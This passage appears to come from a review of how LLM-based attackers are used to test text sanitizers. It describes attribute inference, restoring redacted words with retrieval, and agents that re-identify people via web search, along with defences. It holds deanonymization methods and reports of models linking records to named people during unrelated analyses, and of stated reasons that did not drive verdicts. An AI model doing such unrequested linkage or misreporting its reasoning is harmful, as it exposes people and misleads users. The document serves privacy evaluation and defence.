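There is a good case for counting a correct stereotyped guess as leakage, because a stalker or advertiser can use it whatever its basis, and the topic that prompted it came from the text. But the model would make the same guess about anyone who wrote about lipstick, and a sanitizer could prevent it only by removing the topic. Subtracting the text-free baseline does not resolve this, because it removes only the success the model would have had without any text. Reporting evidence-based and stereotype-based guesses separately is the most informative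 solution.

Staab and colleagues have the attacker rate each of its own guesses 1 if it found direct evidence in the text and 0 if it relied purely on statistical bias. This takes little extra work, but it assumes that a model can accurately report why it made a guess.

Lee's results give some reason to doubt that. The 17-year-old had written formally, and three of the six models attributed his answer to an adult in at least 81% of trials. Across all three texts, those three models did no better than chance, yet they reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. One of them, DeepSeek V4, was the least accurate and most confident of the six. After seeing the correct ages, it mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. However, Lee chose the texts to contradict the stereotype, so they are an unusually hard test.

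Desai and colleagues found a more direct mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its verdicts. When judging whether a human or an AI had written a text, Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models existed. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. On each of the two questions the model answered, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. Testers can check an attacker's supposed evidence in the same way, by deleting it, running the attack again and seeing whether the guess changes.

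A model's stated confidence can still be useful. When Fable 5.2 named an author with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. But recognizing a familiar author is a different task from guessing a stranger's age, so testers need to check the model's confidence ratings against known answers for the attribute they care about.

### How a weak attacker gives a false pass

A sanitizer can pass a test because the attacker was bad, and this happens most easily when the attacking model refuses to answer. Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as their attacker because newer models were less cooperative. GPT-5, for instance, often refused to guess a person's attributes. A tester who counts refusals as wrong answers would credit the sanitizer with protection that came from the model's safety training, which a real attacker could avoid by using another model.

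Suppose an attacker tries to infer an attribute of 100 people, declines to answer for 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Its success rate is 45% if the tester counts refusals as failures and 75% if the tester excludes them. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) found that, with a reasoning model as the attacker, this choice determined whether one sanitizer was measurably more private than another on medical texts. They advise reporting the result both ways.

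Refusal rates also depend on the task and the prompt's wording. Desai and colleagues report that current models rarely refuse to name an author. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 15 times, 12 of them when the prompt said the texts were from a community-college biology final.

Poor instructions can make an attacker model less accurate. In Lee's matching task, adding one sentence about how writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, while mentioning the biology final lowered Claude Fable 5's from 94% to 69%. Instructions should also explain what the sanitizer did, since a real attacker may well know. Duong and colleagues showed the effect of this with a deliberately bad sanitizer that swapped words such as "he" and "she". An attacker unaware of the swap gave the patient's true sex an average probability of 0.25. When told the rule, it gave an average of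 0.77 on the same text.

An attacker can also answer about the wrong person. When Duong and colleagues tested a model on court judgments, it identified the sex of the first person named almost perfectly but tended to give everyone else the same sex. Evaluators could easily mistake its errors about the others for evidence that anonymization had protected them.

Many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, raising this setting from low to maximum increased its success at naming them from 8% to 38%. For very familiar users, it made almost no difference (88% and 89%). A test run at the low setting could therefore miss most of the risk to the less familiar users.

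Two reasonable choices of attacker can give different results. Duong and colleagues compared pairs of sanitized texts using attackers from three model families, and changing the family altered 124 of 504 results. In 119 of these, a difference between the texts became or stopped being statistically clear. In the other five, the ranking of the two sanitizers reversed. The attackers were fairly small, older models, but testing with more than one attacker is sensible at any model size.

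The main remedy is to run the same attack on the unsanitized text as a positive control. If the attacker cannot infer an attribute from that text, its failure on the sanitized version does not show that sanitization protected the attribute. The tester should count refusals separately in both runs, because masking may change how often a model refuses to guess.

RAT-Bench shows why an attacker should also be tested on the unsanitized texts. When the texts stated people's details explicitly, the attacker re-identified 98% to 100% of people before sanitization, so it was clearly strong enough for those texts. When the texts only implied the details, it re-identified only 32% of people before sanitization and an average of 28% after, so sanitization accounts for little of the low final rate.

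Krčo and colleagues chose people whom an attacker could very probably identify from all five of their quasi-identifiers. So either the attacker missed clues, or GPT-4.1, which also wrote the texts, did not make the clues clear enough. The control cannot show which, so a tester would have to read some of the texts to find out, and then use a stronger attacker or better texts before drawing conclusions about the sanitizers.

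## Attackers that restore redacted words

Span reconstruction is easier to score than attribute inference because the original text is the answer key. The tester simply compares the attacker's guesses with the words that the sanitizer removed. (Sanitizers that swap words at random need a different attack, which *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) develops.)

### What a mask still gives away

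Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, use the example of an applicant who lives in the German city of Aachen. Here is a longer version with the city masked:

> The applicant lives in the German city of ██████, works at the university hospital and often cycles into two neighbouring countries.

Suppose an attacker starts with eight candidates: Siemens, Vienna, Cologne, Hamburg, Berlin, Munich, Zittau and Aachen.

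| Clue | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Grammar: people live in places, not companies | Vienna, Cologne, Hamburg, Berlin, Munich, Zittau, Aachen |
| "the German city of" | Cologne, Hamburg, Berlin, Munich, Zittau, Aachen |
| The mask is six characters long | Berlin, Munich, Zittau, Aachen |
| Two other countries within cycling distance | Zittau, Aachen |
| A university hospital | Aachen |

A category tag helps an attacker most when the sentence's grammar allows several kinds of word in the gap. In "She left ██████ in 2015", the mask could hide a town, an employer or a husband, and a place tag rules out the employer and the husband.

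*Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lopresti and Spitz showing that predictable formatting can also leak redacted information. A sanitizer can omit the tags and make every mask the same length, but it has no reason to remove the ordinary words that describe the hospital and the cycling.

### Looking up the missing words

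Charpentier and Lison built an attacker that combines these clues with background reading. It works in four steps:

1. A search program compares the masked document with a library of background texts and keeps the 100 most similar.
2. The attacker cuts those texts into overlapping passages of about 600 characters. For each mask, a second program ranks the passages by how likely they are to contain the missing words. For the masked German city, a good passage would be "Aachen is the westernmost city in Germany".
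3. A language model reads the best passages and the text around the mask, then fills the gap.
4. The attacker moves on to another mask, in random order, until it has filled them all. A correct guess can therefore help with later masks, and a wrong one can mislead.

They tried two language models in the third step. GLM, a small model they trained for the task, read one or two passages per mask. Mistral, a larger general-purpose model they used without further training, read ten.

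The test texts were 298 Wikipedia biographies, 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients, and 127 of the human rights judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. An entity model masked the biographies and notes, while human annotators chose what to mask in the judgments. The table shows the share of masked spans that GLM restored exactly, depending on what was in the library.

| Attacker's library | Biographies | Judgments | Clinical notes |
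|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| Related documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Also the originals of the other texts | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Also the original of the text under attack | 80% | 66% | 91% |

Charpentier and Lison report in their abstract that an attacker can recover up to 80% of masked spans. That figure comes from the last row, where the attacker already has the original text and doesn't need to infer the masked words. The result is still relevant to anyone masking a text that is available elsewhere, because the unmasked words are often enough to find the original.

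The second row is closest to a realistic attack. Its library for the biographies was the rest of English Wikipedia. For the judgments, however, the library included 28,569 court summaries and reports, plus three AI-written articles about each test case, which is more than an attacker would find about most applicants.

For the clinical notes, the library included the patients' own structured records, but these barely improved GLM's results. Charpentier and Lison suspect that the attacker retrieved information poorly from records in that format. If so, the 19% is due more to a weak attacker than to well-protected notes. Both language models are also small by current standards, so a current model would probably restore more from the same libraries. But the biographies and judgments are public, and the models may have memorized some of them. A reconstruction experiment on Czech court texts and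 travel videos examines this problem.

Direct identifiers such as names and case numbers were the hardest to restore. Given related documents, GLM restored under 1% of the direct identifiers in the judgments and 12% of the quasi-identifiers. Charpentier and Lison's results for the judgments don't support their conclusion that an attacker with modest background knowledge can correctly recover most quasi-identifiers. Even under a more lenient score that gives partial credit, the better model reached only 48%.

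Filling in the masks also did little to help identify the applicant in a judgment. A separate model ranked the 127 applicants' names for each judgment. It put the right name in its top ten for 28% of judgments with the masks in place, and for 32% after GLM had filled them using related documents. Random ranking would do so for 8%, so most of the attacker's advantage came from the unmasked text.

### Generating many reconstructions

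An attacker can also generate many reconstructions of a redacted text instead of one best guess. In *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, Gusain and Leith (2024) used BART, a language model trained to repair damaged text, to generate 100 reconstructions of each redacted sentence. They turned each reconstruction into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The number of distinct clusters of vectors could serve as a rough equivalent of k in k-anonymity, since each cluster would represent a different original that plausibly fits.

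A narrow spread among the reconstructions means that the model finds only one kind of sentence that fits, so the redaction has left most of the meaning in place. When Gusain and Leith redacted less than about 20% of the informative words, the reconstructions clustered together, and a simple classifier could still identify the topic, such as whether a medical text was about cancer.

A model's reconstructions of a redacted word can agree with each other and still be wrong. In one example, the missing word was Singapore, but BART's top five completions for "he was stationed at" followed by a mask included Gettysburg, "Ft." and Knox, which fit the military context suggested by "stationed".

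Comparing whole sentences may also be misleading. A hundred reconstructions that each name a different German city would probably have similar vectors, even though the applicant's city was well hidden. A tester who wants to keep the city hidden should count the different cities the model suggests.

Gusain and Leith measured the share of the 100 reconstructions that were gibberish and left counting clusters to future work. This share rose as they redacted more, while the classifier's accuracy fell. Beyond about 80% redaction, nearly all the reconstructions were gibberish and the classifier did no better than chance. The measure depends heavily on the model, because a stronger one might still write sensible sentences where BART could not.

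Removing 80% of the informative words would make most texts useless. *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction* (2025) reports that an earlier method based on differential privacy can require redacting almost 80% of the words, and proposes a method that requires less redaction.

### Placeholders and realistic substitutes

A placeholder shows an attacker where a detail was removed, while a realistic substitute may go unnoticed. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) tested whether this matters. The tool of the same name runs on the user's own computer. It replaces personal details with invented ones before a message goes to a chatbot, then restores the real details in the reply.

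The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, was told that the text had been sanitized and what types of detail had been replaced. Across 100 messages containing 196 hidden values, it recovered three (1.53%) from placeholders and none from substitutes. The three were one person's name and two places.

This trial is too small to show that substitutes are safer. If the two methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would still come from the placeholder method about one time in eight. The messages were also synthetic, and only 70 of the values were names of people or places. The dataset's other types include phone and card numbers, which nobody could guess from context under either method.

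Jathanna argues that a stronger attacker would do no better, because an invented value has no statistical relationship to the real one. This is true of the invented value, but the rest of the sentence can still hint at the original. If a sanitizer changes Aachen to Bremen but keeps the detail that the applicant cycles into two neighbouring countries, an attacker could use that detail to infer Aachen. Jathanna accepts that context can sometimes rule out nearly every other answer.

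Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *BodhiPromptShield*, with 1,237 questions. Each question gave the attacker a sensitive fact with one value missing and four options of the same kind, such as four names, so guessing would score 25%. When the sanitized text no longer contained the value, the attacker chose correctly 67% of the time with Presidio's placeholders and 60% with substitutes, though these percentages cover slightly different sets of questions. Over all 1,237 questions, substitutes lowered the attacker's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points more than placeholders did.

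Substitutes helped, but the attacker still scored far above chance against both methods. Real attackers rarely have a list of four options to choose from, so these rates are higher than they would usually achieve. Human readers who weren't given the options judged that 24% to 53% of the facts could still be inferred, depending on the sanitizer.

Substitutes worked better against a larger attacker. When Ma and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, accuracy on the missing values fell from 60% to 49% with substitutes and barely changed with placeholders. In 25 cases the larger model rejected all four options, usually because the text gave the fake value, which was not among them.

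This protection depends on the attacker believing that the substitute names are real. When Maier and colleagues told the model in their shortlist test that the names were substitutes, its success rate on the court judgments rose from 11% to 16.5%. An attacker can also replace each substitute with a tag. When Maier and colleagues did this to all 1,268 judgments, they recovered the placeholder version exactly, and with it the 34% success rate that placeholders had allowed. A real attacker would first have to work out which names were fake, but that is easy if the sanitizer replaced them all.

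Substitutes also help when the sanitizer misses some names, because a real name is hard to spot among fake ones. According to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, hiding missed identifiers this way can stop human readers from recognizing about 70% of those left in clinical text. The paper also describes a weakness in tools that always give a person the same substitute. If Ruth Calder becomes Joan Mercer in fifty messages and the tool misses her real name once, an attacker who notices can connect her to all fifty.

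The choice of sanitization method seems to matter less when the attacker is looking for the person instead of the missing words. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) trained a classifier to match 127 sanitized judgments to 254 possible people. It identified 14 applicants when the sanitizer deleted the details, 15 when it invented substitutes and 17 when it used category tags. These differences are too small to rank the methods. But the substitutes distorted the judgments. For instance, they turned Turkish, Polish and British applicants into Brazilians, Canadians and Mexicans, which would give false results to anyone studying the cases by nationality.

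### Exact matches and near misses

Many reconstruction tests count a guess as correct only if it matches the original exactly. If the redacted word were "Aachen", a guess of "Aix-la-Chapelle" would score zero, even though it is the French name for the same city. A guess of "Würselen", a neighboring town, would also score zero, even though a stalker who searched there would be very close.

Arunagiri and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered less than a tenth of what their tool had redacted from a set of documents. Their score counts only exact token matches. If the attacker guessed 2.4 million dollars for a redacted revenue of 2.41 million, the figure would count as unrecovered, even though a competitor would have learned nearly everything it wanted.

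Longer passages make the problem worse because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Xin and colleagues give the example "Auscultation of the lungs does not reveal any significant abnormalities", which a model reworded as "A thorough examination of the patient's lungs did not uncover any notable issues". The two sentences have similar medical meanings but share few words.

As an alternative to exact matching, Charpentier and Lison also gave partial credit by measuring the share of words in each guess that appear in the original, so "Macron" scores 100% against "President Emmanuel Macron". They call this token recall, but it is different from the share of identifier tokens that a sanitizer masks. On the court judgments, with related documents in the library, Mistral scored 11% on exact matches and 47% on this measure. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*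 (2025) uses both measures to evaluate a later attack on these judgments.

Word overlap can also overstate leakage. If an attacker guesses "3 March 2011" for "12 March 2004", one of the three words matches, but the date is wrong by almost seven years.

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* calls exact matching naive and uses a looser rule to judge an attacker's guesses. The attacker gets five guesses, and a guess counts as correct if it shares the base form of an informative word with the original or, for names, a run of four letters. "Turkey" therefore matches "Turkish". The sanitizer proposed five replacements for each detail, ordered from specific to general, and a model tried to guess the original from each. For about 22% of the details, the model succeeded with all five replacements.

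That rule would still miss Aix-la-Chapelle, and it could accept the wrong literature institute because of the word "literature". For dates, the researchers made an exception and required the full date, because the sanitizer often shortened "3 August 2003" to "August 2003" and any guess that repeated the month would otherwise have counted as a success. Testers can avoid such problems by deciding in advance how close a guess must be to count for each type of detail, such as a neighbouring town or a date within a week, and reporting those near misses alongside the exact matches.

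## Attackers that look for the person behind the text

An attacker can also try to identify the person directly, without first recovering the removed words. Tests of this kind come closest to the identification that privacy law is about. They are hard to run because the tester has to know who the person is.

### Matching documents to a list of people

The older design uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, with one category for each person on a list. *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents* (Manzanares-Salor, Sánchez and Lison, 2024) proposed it as a better measure of risk than recall. The tester trains the classifier to recognize each person from background texts about them, then gives it the sanitized documents. The risk is the share of documents it assigns to the right person. The previous section described a test of this type, in which the classifier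 identified 14 to 17 of 127 court applicants.

Unlike recall, the test counts any masking that works. A sanitizer can protect Ruth Calder by hiding either her town or her profession, since neither is enough on its own to identify her. If annotators marked both, a tool that hides only one scores 50% recall, although she may be just as hard to find as if it had hidden both.

The result depends heavily on who is on the list and what the attacker knows about them. In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the test on hospital admission notes. In the easier version, the attacker had background information on only the 50 patients whose notes were in the dataset. In the harder one, it had background information on 500 people, only 50 of whom were in the dataset. After ordinary de-identification, the classifier picked the right patient 99.6% of the time in the easier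 version and 99.3% in the harder one, compared with 2% and 0.2% for random guessing.

Those rates are less alarming than they look because the researchers had no outside information about the patients and had a language model write the background texts from the notes themselves. The classifier was in effect matching two summaries of the same note, and a neighbour or an employer would know far less than those texts contained. The test is more useful for comparing sanitizers. When Baroud and colleagues added noise only to indirect identifiers, such as family details and relative dates, the rates fell to 26% and 8% at their strictest setting.

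Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Deanonymisation risk* (2025) goes further and treats the classifier test as suitable only for artificial tasks, such as recognizing well-known twentieth-century actors from their Wikipedia pages. That is a little harsh, given the results on court judgments, but a real attacker seldom starts with both a list that is sure to include the right person and a text about everyone on it.

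### Agents with web search

An agent with web search runs a search, reads the results and decides what to look for next, so it needs neither the list nor the training.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested such an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who these users were because their forum profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links, but left in details such as employers and interests. The agent then tried to name the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the others. Its precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

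People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page have probably written more about themselves than people who are trying to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues note. In two smaller Reddit samples, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many in the second group had discussed software jobs in general terms, so little remained to search for once the direct identifiers were removed.

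### From one person to thousands

The agent's success is hard to analyse, because nobody outside the search company knows how much of the work the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate attack that matches people across two fixed collections of profiles. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model condenses each person's posts into a summary of facts and interests.
2. **Search.** A program compares the summaries by meaning and shortlists the closest candidates.
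3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlist with the target and picks one candidate or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The attack ranks its matches by confidence and discards those below a cut-off.

The researchers used it to look for 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the cut-off set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the attack found 45.1% of them. Without the reasoning stage it found 4.4%, and an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method found 0.1%. So most of the gain came from having a model compare the candidates, which used to need a person.

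A larger pool of candidates gave surprisingly little protection. At 90% precision, the attack found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The amount of text mattered more. In another test, the researchers matched Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films. The attack found 3% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed at least ten.

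These tests assumed that every target had an account to find. In practice many people don't, and an attacker who names someone anyway will be wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a matching account. Among those targets, T is the share the attack matches to the correct account, and W is the share it matches to the wrong one. F is the share of targets without a matching account whom the attack still matches to some account.

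Suppose T is 50% and both W and F are 2%. If every target has an account, precision is 0.5 ÷ 0.52, or 96%. If only one target in a hundred has an account, precision falls to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0002 + 0.0198), or 20%. With the same T, W and F, four of every five people the attack names are then the wrong ones.

An attacker can respond by raising the cut-off. Lermen and colleagues tested the attack on Reddit histories split into an earlier and a later half. They estimate that it could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of matchable users even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that precision would require at most about one false match per million people without an account. They tested only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low, so the estimate is very uncertain.

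### Real interviews without an answer key

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted some details. The interviews soon became the usual test case for agents, since the people in them were real and had not named themselves.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model classified 24 of them as mentioning published work, and an agent then searched for the publications. The agent returned seven matches with very high confidence. Li checked these by hand against the full interviews and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

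Finding the publication doesn't always identify the interviewee, because most papers have several authors, but some of the six were theses, which have only one. In several cases the interviewee said little at first, then gave the details that identified the project in response to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, nine of them correctly in the researchers' judgment. It refused or abstained on the other 22, so safety training may account for some of the apparent protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) attacked all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, except for one case found by a different route. That rate is much lower than Li's six out of 24 because most of the interviews weren't about published research.

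Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm whether these identifications are correct. Checking by hand catches obvious mistakes, and repeated runs catch unstable guesses, but an agent can name the same wrong person every time. The people the agent failed to identify are a bigger problem for a tester, who cannot tell whether they were well hidden or the agent searched badly.

When Li reported the matches, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That may settle the question of consent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to publish interviews and intends redaction to protect the participants.

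### Linkage during ordinary tasks

The agents described so far were asked to find someone. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents also link anonymous records to named people when the user only wants an analysis. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives an agent two tables of ten records each, one anonymized and one with identities, with exactly one person in both. The tables stay the same while the request changes. A user may ask whether customers who write reviews spend more, ask for any customer who appears in both tables, or name a customer and ask for that person's anonymous record.

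The table shows how often each model identified the person in both tables, averaged over 60 pairs of tables.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a named person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 linked the records in most of the harmless tasks. Ko and colleagues kept only tasks that needed both tables, and lining up the records is a natural way to start, which makes this result less alarming. But the linking was avoidable, since GPT-5 completed 87% of the harmless tasks and identified the person in only 13%.

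InferLink shows that a model may link people without being asked, but its tests use tidy tables with one clear match, so they don't measure how often this happens in prose. Ko and colleagues also tested 30 masked ChatGPT conversations and identified one user. They could confirm the match because the logs came from their own group of at most twelve people.

### Synthetic interviews about real people

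Wen and Li built AgentDoxx so that guesses could be checked against known identities, which the Anthropic interviews lack. They started with people who had posted on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and invite questions. They kept 822 whose posts linked to a working web page with usable details, and a language model listed facts about each person from those pages. GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview with each person, modelled on Anthropic's, with eight questions about using AI at work.

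The model had instructions to hint at direct identifiers instead of stating them. Two other models flagged interviews that gave too much away or contradicted the facts, and people reviewed those by hand. The researchers also removed every personal name. About half of the listed facts appeared in the interviews, nearly half of those in the first answer, where interviewees describe their job.

Thirty volunteers tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. They judged about 70% of each kind to be real. So these interviews read convincingly, although this doesn't show that real interviewees reveal as much about themselves.

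The test had fifteen configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as how long it reasons or whether it can search. All were instructed to identify the interviewee. Those with search could run up to ten searches, and the search tool hid results from r/IAmA.

The best five configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. An answer counted if any of the agent's candidates was correct. In the six strongest configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of candidates were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the candidates that these models had marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong candidates without checking them.

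Three models identified many people with no search at all. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, got 15% to 28% of the interviews right from what they had learned in training. None could have memorized the interviews, which were new, but they evidently knew of the people. (A later section deals with memory as a confound in attack tests.)

Search helped every model that the researchers tested with and without it, but often it only confirmed a name the model had already guessed. For 22% of the interviews, Kimi K3 searched for the right name no later than the round in which it first appeared in the results. For 19%, the name appeared in the results first. When the researchers reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 identified 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second.

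The agents struggled most with getting the right person into the search results. Once the name appeared there, they identified the person 91% of the time, and every configuration with search except Llama-4 Maverick exceeded 88%. But even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of interviews. Searching longer did not reliably help, since the five best configurations differed sixfold in running time but hardly at all in accuracy. The details worth removing are therefore the ones that make a good search query.

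Stronger models have appeared since the test, and progress has been quick. On the subset used to test defences, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 used search to identify 42% of people, and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of that gap is because GPT-4.1 Mini is a smaller model.

### Six defences

Wen and Li tested the defences on 143 of the interviews, using twelve of the configurations. They picked only interviews that at least one of the twelve had already solved, so the accuracy without any defence is much higher than 48%. This choice may also make the defences look slightly more effective than they are, because an agent that found somebody once could fail on a second run even with the text unchanged.

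| Defence | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Entity masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Attack-informed paraphrasing | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Attack-informed redaction | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Privacy instruction to the agent | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

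A real attacker would choose a good model, so the last column matters more than the mean, which includes several weak attackers and one that could not search.

Presidio, which masks named entities, changed very little because the interviews contained few of them. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a period of years. The researchers had also removed people's names beforehand, so the result shows what masking adds to already redacted text.

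Wen and Li report that at least one attacker succeeded on 85.3% of the masked interviews, but Kimi K3 alone also scored 85.3%. The share for all twelve attackers together must be higher unless Kimi K3 found everyone the other eleven found. The results for false details suggest that it is higher, since the best single attacker identified 57% of people, while 69% were identified by at least one of the twelve. The combined figure is the relevant one for anyone publishing a text, because they can't choose who attacks it.

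**Attack-informed redaction.** This defence uses earlier attacks to identify which phrases help reveal who a person is. A model read the agents' searches and marked the passages that had helped them. The researchers then trained a smaller model to find such passages in new interviews, and deleted what it found. The agents' accuracy fell much further than with entity masking, but the tool also removed about six times as much text.

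Paraphrasing the same kind of passages gave 48.4%, slightly worse than masking entities and then paraphrasing, although it changed less of the text. So it isn't clear how much of the protection came from choosing the right passages and how much from deleting more. The small model had also learned from the same attackers that tested it. A fairer test would use a held-out attacker, one not used to build the sanitizer.

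**False details.** Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well as attack-informed redaction and changed a third as many characters. Character counts understate the damage, because the interview is now untrue. The sanitizer also had the full list of facts about each person, which a real one would have to work out from the text. Several of the reasoning models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors, and identified the person from what was left.

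Wen and Li did not measure whether the altered interviews were still useful for research, so their results can't show which defence best balances privacy and usefulness. The interviews were also synthetic. A later section covers AURA, a defence for real interviews.

### Names withheld and names retrieved

The privacy instruction had the lowest mean accuracy, but unlike the other defences, it leaves the text unchanged and tells the agent not to identify anyone. An attacker who controls the agent would leave the instruction out, so it could only help when the company running the agent adds it and the user can't remove it.

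Even then, the result depends on the model. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting fell from over 95% to zero, while Llama-4 Maverick's rose from 43% to 48%.

The instruction changed the agents' answers more than their searches. Agents withheld the name in 989 of all 1,716 runs, but in 37% of those runs, the name had already appeared in their search results. One agent ran eight searches, two of them containing the real name, retrieved eight pages about the person and then returned an empty list.

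A test that checks only the final answer would count that run as a success, so Wen and Li measure leakage in the answer separately from leakage in the search record. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored zero for leakage in their answers, but Gemini had retrieved the name for 62% of the interviews and Terra for 18%. This matters to the person named because the name is now in the agent's logs, and a query containing it has gone to a search company.

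In 58% of the runs where the agent withheld the name, it still described the person, often giving their occupation, institution and field of research. One answer named two institutions and an unusual academic post. Anyone could find the name in a minute by putting that description into a search engine, so a tester should give the agent's answer to a second attacker before counting it as safe.

In InferLink, a similar instruction cut linkage during harmless tasks to between 0% and 7%. The models' completion rate on those tasks fell by a modest 5 to 10 percentage points. However, Ko and colleagues measured only whether the agent identified someone in the dialogue.

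### People wrongly named

A failed attack can still hurt someone. When the right name was in the search results but the agent chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. That person would then appear to have said whatever was in an interview they never gave.

An attacker's accuracy doesn't show how often it names the wrong person. Suppose two sanitizers each cut an attacker's success to 35%. In the remaining cases, the attacker names no one with the first sanitizer but names strangers with the second. The scores are the same, but the second sanitizer has moved the harm to other people. The risk seems greatest when a sanitizer adds false details, since they may happen to fit a real person. Wen and Li recommend judging defences on misidentification as well, which requires testers to report wrong names separately from abstentions.

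### People and texts that are harder to identify

Everyone in AgentDoxx had identified themselves on a public forum and linked to a page about themselves. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders or chief executives made up over 40% of the sample. Wen and Li point out that the results are therefore not an estimate for the general public.

The rates also varied widely by profession. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors. One possible reason is that a university page and a list of publications point to one professor, while a whole cast shares a film credit. The interviews with actors also contained a smaller share of the known facts about them, so the gap may reflect differences in the texts as much as differences between the people.

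In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with a code in place of each name, and journalists identified one user from the searches. Ko and colleagues gave a web-search agent 40 of these histories, chosen because each had over 200 searches and kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

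d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, got a very different result with newer data. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized searches with rival search engines. Six researchers spent three weeks trying to identify people in a sample, using language models to build profiles and suggest matches. They targeted 98,501 people, mostly speakers and other participants at public events, and Google checked the suggested matches against its own records. The team had correctly identified 0.094% of its targets, or roughly 90 people. Alphabet funded the study but had no part in designing it or choosing the attacks.

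Those targets had public trails too, so a trail alone is not enough for an attacker. The AOL data kept each user's searches together, whereas the Google data came in short sessions that the team had to link. Under the study's rules, the team also could not target friends or relatives, who are often the easiest people to recognize.

Although the success rate was low, a confirmed match took about three hours of work and cost €105 on average, which d'Entremont and colleagues consider too little to deter anyone. The team couldn't tell whether a target was in the data, so the rate for people who were in it is probably higher than 0.094%.

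## Turning an attacker's guesses into a leakage figure

If an attacker guesses the sex of 100 writers from sanitized text and gets 60 right, that figure overstates what the text leaked, because tossing a coin would have got about 50 right. Raw accuracy includes both what the attacker learned from the text and what it could have guessed without it.

### Subtracting the text-free baseline

The simplest correction is to run the attack again without the text and subtract the result:

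leakage = accuracy with the sanitized text − accuracy with no text

For the 100 writers, leakage for sex is 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points. If the same attacker gets 40% of occupations right with the text and 5% without it, occupation leaks 35 points. The text therefore exposes occupation more than sex, even though the attacker's raw accuracy is lower for occupation.

Duong and colleagues use a version that also allows for how much room the attacker had to improve. For each person, they compare the probability p that the attacker gives the true value after reading the text with the probability b that it gives without the text:

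leakage score = (p − b) ÷ (1 − b)

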